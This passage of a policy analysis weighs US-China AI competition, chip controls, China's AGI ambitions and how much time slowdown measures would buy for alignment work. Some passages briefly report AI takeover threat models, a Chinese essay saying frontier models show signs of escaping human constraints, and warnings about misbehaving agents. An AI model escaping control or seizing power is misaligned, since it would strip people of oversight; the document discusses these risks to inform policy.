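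OpenAI's position is less clear. In September, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Nvidia, AMD and Google asked Congress to leave chip tracking out of the defence bill. The group also argued that the bill on chipmaking machines would undermine diplomacy. According to Roll Call, Anthropic was the notable exception among the major AI companies. OpenAI may not agree with everything in the trade group's letter. Still, its executives talk openly about having reached AGI, so a company can evidently believe AGI is near without campaigning for stricter controls. OpenAI also wants to build and sell computing services around the world, which is easier if foreign customers don't think the US government is monitoring their chips.

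Nvidia has the most to lose from a permanent ban. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, but still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. In 2025 it lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Its case for selling widely is strongest if AGI is far off.

Nvidia has started to make concessions on enforcement. On 30 November it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to install software that can track its chips for government audits. This could help catch smuggling well before a new sales ban affects any Chinese model, provided that the companies most likely to divert chips use the software.

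## Is China racing towards AGI?

The Chinese government, the experts who advise it and the companies that train the country's models have different beliefs about AGI, so one group's beliefs can be poor evidence of another's. However, American officials who want chip controls, and lab leaders who want to move fast, often assume that China is racing to build AGI.

### What Beijing wants from AI

The government's main AI policy, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing, health care and scientific research. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets without building anything close to AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI.

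In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, Beijing says it will "explore pathways" towards AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (that is, not convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors, and Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Beijing is evidently willing to run a crash programme, but so far it has done so for chips rather than AGI.

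Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chips is even better evidence that China is not racing towards AGI. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would probably have let in as many of the chips as it could get.

The best-known argument that China isn't racing towards AGI is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke's article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. They also find it unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI, and see no sign of a major state project to build it. They conclude that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify racing.

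The article dates from the second half of 2025, before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics, so some of those advisers may have changed their minds. The lack of a Chinese state project is also weaker evidence than it seems, because private companies, not the government, are building AGI in the United States. A fair comparison has to include what Chinese companies are doing.

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan puts Microsoft's AI spending at about $80 billion in 2025, and says that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, roughly $7 billion, in June 2026, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林 [Lin], 2026). That is about as much as the four American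 companies planned to spend every four days.

Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, though, since Chinese companies have less money to raise and fewer chips to buy.

### What the labs want

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked to investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but one of its institutional investors did, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温 [Li and Wen], 2026).

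Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only towards AGI and that its products are by-products of that work. In his view, AI has already learned to reason step by step and to act as an agent, and the next step is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Liang thinks such a model could do everything people can, including developing its own successor, and he calls that point a singularity. An investor asked when continual learning would arrive, but he gave no date.

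American labs hold much the same view, but many Chinese scientists expect slower progress. Qian finds that they often expect human-level intelligence to come from acting in the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, thinks AI must learn first by talking to people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally by using a robot body. Robots take much longer to gather experience than software does, so anyone who holds this view has less reason to hurry. Liang, by contrast, expects robots to come after the singularity. Qian suspects that the slower view appeals to Chinese scientists partly because China has few advanced chips and many factories. The American view likewise suits a country with plenty of chips.

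Chinese companies other than DeepSeek also talk about AGI. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may work hard towards AGI without thinking that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

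Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics believes Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people realise. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security. That plan would be dangerous if they caught up before anyone had found working solutions.

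For now, Chinese labs lack the resources to match their ambitions. DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that matching the largest American models would take 50,000 much newer Nvidia chips for training alone. He also thought China had too many companies building large models, which scattered its resources. If the government were in a hurry, it could make these companies pool them.

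### The *Qiushi* essay

People who take AGI seriously have gained influence in Beijing since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who has his own theory of AGI, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. A national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's funding round in June 2026, although the largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. But much of the government's new support for AI after DeepSeek's breakthrough went towards adoption.

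On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

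The warning is a single sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay may express only the journal's view.

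Still, the sentence was deliberate, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated it eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). In September, when American researchers were giving similar warnings, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The essay shows that a writer in the Party's own journal can now make this argument, but not that Beijing has changed its policy.

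### Why alarm could lead to a race or to restraint

If China's leaders decided that AGI was near, their response would depend on what they feared most. They would want to build AGI first or stop the Americans if they most feared an American AGI, but they would want everyone to slow down if they most feared losing control of any AGI. Qing Yuan expresses both worries, since the essay also criticizes countries that impose unilateral export controls and form exclusive clubs.

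China's chip programme is a precedent for the first response. China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades, but Chan says American controls under Trump and then Biden greatly accelerated the effort. A late programme to build AGI could be more dangerous than an early one. In December 2025, Dean Ball said he was glad that China didn't seem AGI-pilled, because a country that starts late pays more to catch up. But without enough chips, China couldn't catch up by spending alone, so it might skip safety tests, steal American models or sabotage American data centres.

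The same weakness gives China a reason to prefer restraint, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from calling it off than the leader does. The Communist Party also guards its control over Chinese society closely, so it has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI experts launched an association, with government support, to work with other countries on AI safety, and Beijing has since agreed to a hotline with Washington. But Americans may suspect that China wants a slowdown only to catch up, so China would probably have to accept inspections to be believed.

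Chinese leaders would also need to think that a deal was possible. If they believed the US would never slow down, they would have little to negotiate about even if they feared losing control of AGI, and they might decide that a Chinese AGI was at least safer than an American one.

### How each side misreads the other

Americans who search Chinese speeches for the term "AGI" can miss what the labs are doing. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, said in 2025 that its AI system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out that both were pursuing something like recursive self-improvement, but neither used the term. The institute linked its work to the government's AI Plus targets instead.

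Readers can just as easily overestimate how seriously China is pursuing AGI. Zhipu's chief executive described a path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company's public share offering, and Liang was also talking to investors. Chinese scientists also present AGI research as a way to meet the state's economic goals, which can make official support for AGI look stronger than it is. The Chinese phrase for AGI probably meant only "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017, but the 2026 plan lists general-purpose models separately from AGI.

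Beijing has similar trouble interpreting American statements. It sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). This is understandable, since Amodei's plan pairs a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China.

### Could talk of a race start one?

Thompson often hears Bessent's argument that America can't slow down because China won't. A Chinese official could make the same argument about America. Sihao Huang, who studies Chinese AI, described this to 80,000 Hours as a prisoner's dilemma.

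American officials make the dilemma worse when they describe the race as one that nobody can risk losing. Sheehan says Bessent has claimed that "it's all over" if America loses AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that an American superintelligence could do the same to China. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would give China such an advantage. Some Chinese scholars are sceptical too. The introduction to Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* describes the American pursuit of superintelligence as a costly and risky bet, which is a reason for China not to make the same bet.

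China's leaders seem to react more to American actions than to American rhetoric. American companies have warned of a race since at least 2017, but this hasn't yet led China to start a crash programme for AGI. In March 2026, Beijing was still only promising to "explore" AGI. By contrast, it responded to American chip controls with an enormous programme of its own.

Talk of an AI race with China could still start one indirectly, by helping American labs get lighter regulation and move faster until Beijing felt it had to respond. A pause in development or a deal on chips would be better evidence of American intentions than softer rhetoric.

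### Signs that China had changed course

Some signs of a Chinese crash programme for AGI deserve far more attention than others. The best are actions Beijing would be much less likely to take without such a programme. To use invented numbers, suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has secretly started one. If travel limits on researchers are 90% likely with a programme and 60% likely without one, seeing them should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 27%. If the government is 60% likely to pool the labs' chips with a programme but only 3% likely to do so without one, seeing that should raise the estimate from 20% to about 83%.

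| Possible sign | Position by December 2026 | Could it have another cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel limits on researchers | In force, and widening | Yes, fear of losing talent and trade secrets |
| State money in a leading lab | A national fund has invested in DeepSeek | Yes, ordinary industrial policy |
| Labs stop publishing their best models | Liang says DeepSeek will keep publishing its best | Yes, closed models can earn more |
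| The government pools the labs' chips | No public sign | Probably not on a large scale |
| Leaders set a date for AGI | No public sign | Hardly |

The travel limits are the strongest of these signs so far. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May. By late September the rule also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relayed another Bloomberg report. A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September allows the government to stop people leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national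 security'* (2026)).

These limits show that Beijing considers AI researchers a strategic asset. Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. But a country might do all of this to protect a valuable industry, without believing in AGI.

Pooling would be harder to explain away or hide. Thousands of engineers would notice if their company's chips went to another lab, and cloud customers would notice if capacity suddenly disappeared. DeepSeek's releases are easier still for outsiders to watch. Liang told investors that the company publishes the same models it uses itself, so if it stopped publishing them, analysts would have good reason to ask whether the decision was his.

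## How large is the American lead, and how much delay can it buy?

Even if China isn't racing towards AGI, its labs will keep improving their models while American labs slow down. How long the US can slow down without being overtaken therefore depends on the size of its lead, which is hard to measure.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

By Parekh's account, Amodei thinks the American lead is seldom more than six to twelve months. Comparisons of released models mostly give less.

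*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a closed model on public sale had first scored as well. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came out on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

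Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and the change is small enough to be noise. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

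Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed models by about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length. It also finds that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla's example of a leading closed model is Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about a work week, so closed models may no longer be improving more slowly than open ones.

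### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmarks probably understate how far the followers are behind, because the questions can end up in training data and developers can tune models to do well on them. Private questions are harder to prepare for, so the eight-to-ten-month figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

Raschka points out that comparisons of released models also miss models that labs keep private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 but didn't put a model of the same class on general sale until June. Dating that level of ability from June therefore understates Anthropic's lead by about two months. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but Liang says DeepSeek publishes the same models it uses.

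Benchmarks can also miss differences in useful work. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A Chinese model could match last summer's American model on a test while customers still pay several times more for the newest American one.

Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret, because the gap then partly measures how long copying takes. The gap could stay at three or four months for years without showing how fast the labs doing the copying would advance on their own.

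Finally, the American lead is the time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model, and looking back doesn't measure that. On the index Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody will know how long the lead is until a Chinese lab reaches 368.

Most of these corrections raise the estimate from Raschka's two or three months towards Amodei's range. Nine months, the middle of that range, is possible, but a government that planned on it would be taking a considerable risk.

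### What a slowdown would delay

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several measures would gain. If a 60-to-90-day waiting period began in January 2027, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He expects a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The delay to the second milestone is longer because using an older model slows a lab more as AI does more of the research.

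These figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. If labs could use minor upgrades immediately, the rule would gain less time.

Gould and Bostock used the same project's takeoff model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

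Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining produces a much shorter delay. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a little too low. Research on better training methods continues during the postponement. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, they improve by about 23% in six weeks. The delayed run would start with those better methods and recover some of the lost time. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving the models they already have.

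Limiting the computing power that labs use to make models more capable would delay progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a lab's computing power that goes to this work. In their example, a lab that now uses 64% of its computing power this way would move most of that to serving customers and safety research. The lab would log every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would check the totals it published. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

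All these estimates are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project's model had already badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research by November. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a similar model and changed one assumption, how quickly AI learns to judge whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. This moved the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of twenty months, which is longer than any of the delays above.

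The estimated delays may be more reliable than the estimated dates, because an error that affects the forecast with a waiting period also affects the one without it, and so partly cancels when the two are compared. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a rule that makes labs do research with older models has its largest effect when takeoff is fast. So if AI is speeding up research less than the forecasters think, a waiting period would gain less time, though it would also be less needed.

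### A budget for nine months

The table shows how much of a nine-month lead and of a four-month lead would remain after each delay, assuming that China advances at the same speed whatever the US does.

| American measure | Delay | With a nine-month lead | With a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Almost 9 months ahead | Almost 4 months ahead |
| 14-day wait | About 1 month | 8 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
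| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 4 to 5.5 months ahead | Between half a month ahead and 1 month behind |
| 15% cap on computing power | About 12 months | 3 months behind | 8 months behind |
| The extra year or two Amodei would like | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 15 months behind | 8 to 20 months behind |

(The rows use slightly different milestones. The waits are measured by the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and the cap by the delay to the intelligence explosion.)

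The US would also want to hold part of its lead in reserve, because it might have overestimated that lead. If it reserved three months of a nine-month lead, it could delay for six months. That is long enough for the waiting period Amodei recommends but only half the shorter delay he hopes for.

This may be too gloomy, because slower American progress would probably slow China too. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If each month of American delay also delays China by a fraction *s* of a month, a lead of *L* months lasts for

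delay = *L* / (1 − *s*)

With *L* = 9 and *s* = 0.5, the US could delay for 18 months before China caught up, or for 12 months if it wanted to keep a three-month lead. With a four-month lead and the same *s*, China would catch up after eight months of delay. So the US could delay for a year or two without falling behind if its lead is near the top of the estimates and China relies heavily on American work.

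But nobody has measured *s*. It could even be negative if the Chinese government saw an American slowdown as its chance to win and gave Chinese labs more chips.

A slowdown might also delay the US less than planned. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The company has also warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might cause little or no overall delay. That is plausible, but one company's bad year is weak evidence that careful labs progress just as fast.

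### Does a lead grow once AI does the research?

A lab whose AI does the research can turn extra chips into extra researchers. Parrack therefore thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, which is nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, because extra researchers and experiments bring diminishing returns. If the two started level and neither copied the other, after a year the American lab would have done almost 23 months of its rival's work, putting it about eleven months ahead.

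That advantage could allow a long slowdown. Suppose the American lab accepts the 15% cap while the Chinese lab uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. The American lab would still have about 80% as much computing power for this work as the Chinese lab. By Parrack's ratio, its research would be about 90% as fast, so its lead would shrink by little more than a month each year, rather than the twelve months assumed in the budget table.

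The two results differ so much because the table assumes China keeps its present pace, while this calculation assumes it has only its own research to rely on. Which is closer to the truth depends mainly on how much Chinese labs gain from copying and whether they could do without it.

China could narrow the difference by pooling its chips. An older AI Futures Project post explained that five times the computing power gave the US a lead of only three to six months because each country divided its chips among many companies, and the lead depends on how many chips one project can use. If China combined all its computing power and four American labs equally divided nine times that amount, each lab would have 2.25 times the Chinese total instead of 3.5. Under the same 15% cap, each American lab's research would then be only about 70% as fast as the Chinese project's, and the lab's lead would shrink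 by more than three months a year.

Theft could end the lead much faster. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab soon trains AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Faster research would make theft worse for the US, because a thief could gain years of progress in one night. Parrack therefore sees better security as one of the best uses of a slowdown. Spending months on security shortens the lead but makes what remains harder to steal.

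### How much time does safety need?

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" of alignment work, but Lifland doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's July plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. That is about thirteen years after the project now expects AI to take over AI research.

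Amodei and Lifland may partly be using different standards. In August the AI Futures Project gave an example, using numbers it called highly uncertain, in which a full-speed takeoff had a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation in the US alone reduced that chance to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. That is a large reduction, but few people would accept a 40% chance of permanently losing control of the world. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei that a short delay helps enormously and with Lifland that it isn't nearly enough.

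But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the US could probably achieve this, although Amodei doesn't say so outright. That would be a much bolder claim than the one about a year or two, and Amodei doesn't show how much time it would take to reduce the risks that far.

The existing evidence doesn't settle how much a year of delay would help alignment research. Anthropic's automated researchers quickly reduced known faults in small models, which suggests that researchers could make a lot of progress in a year once they know what to fix. But models are still poor at choosing between research proposals, and nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence. If the hard part is discovering which faults matter, fixing them faster won't save much time.

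The timing of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. A constant cap on computing power provides most of its delay earlier, while models are weaker. That is a reason to save the lead until it is most useful. But China could steal the lead before the US uses it, and if takeoff is fast, a government may not recognise the right moment until it has passed.

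Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano wants labs to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, rather than until a set date. Nobody would have to guess in advance how long the work will take, but the US would still need to decide what to do if it lost its lead before then.
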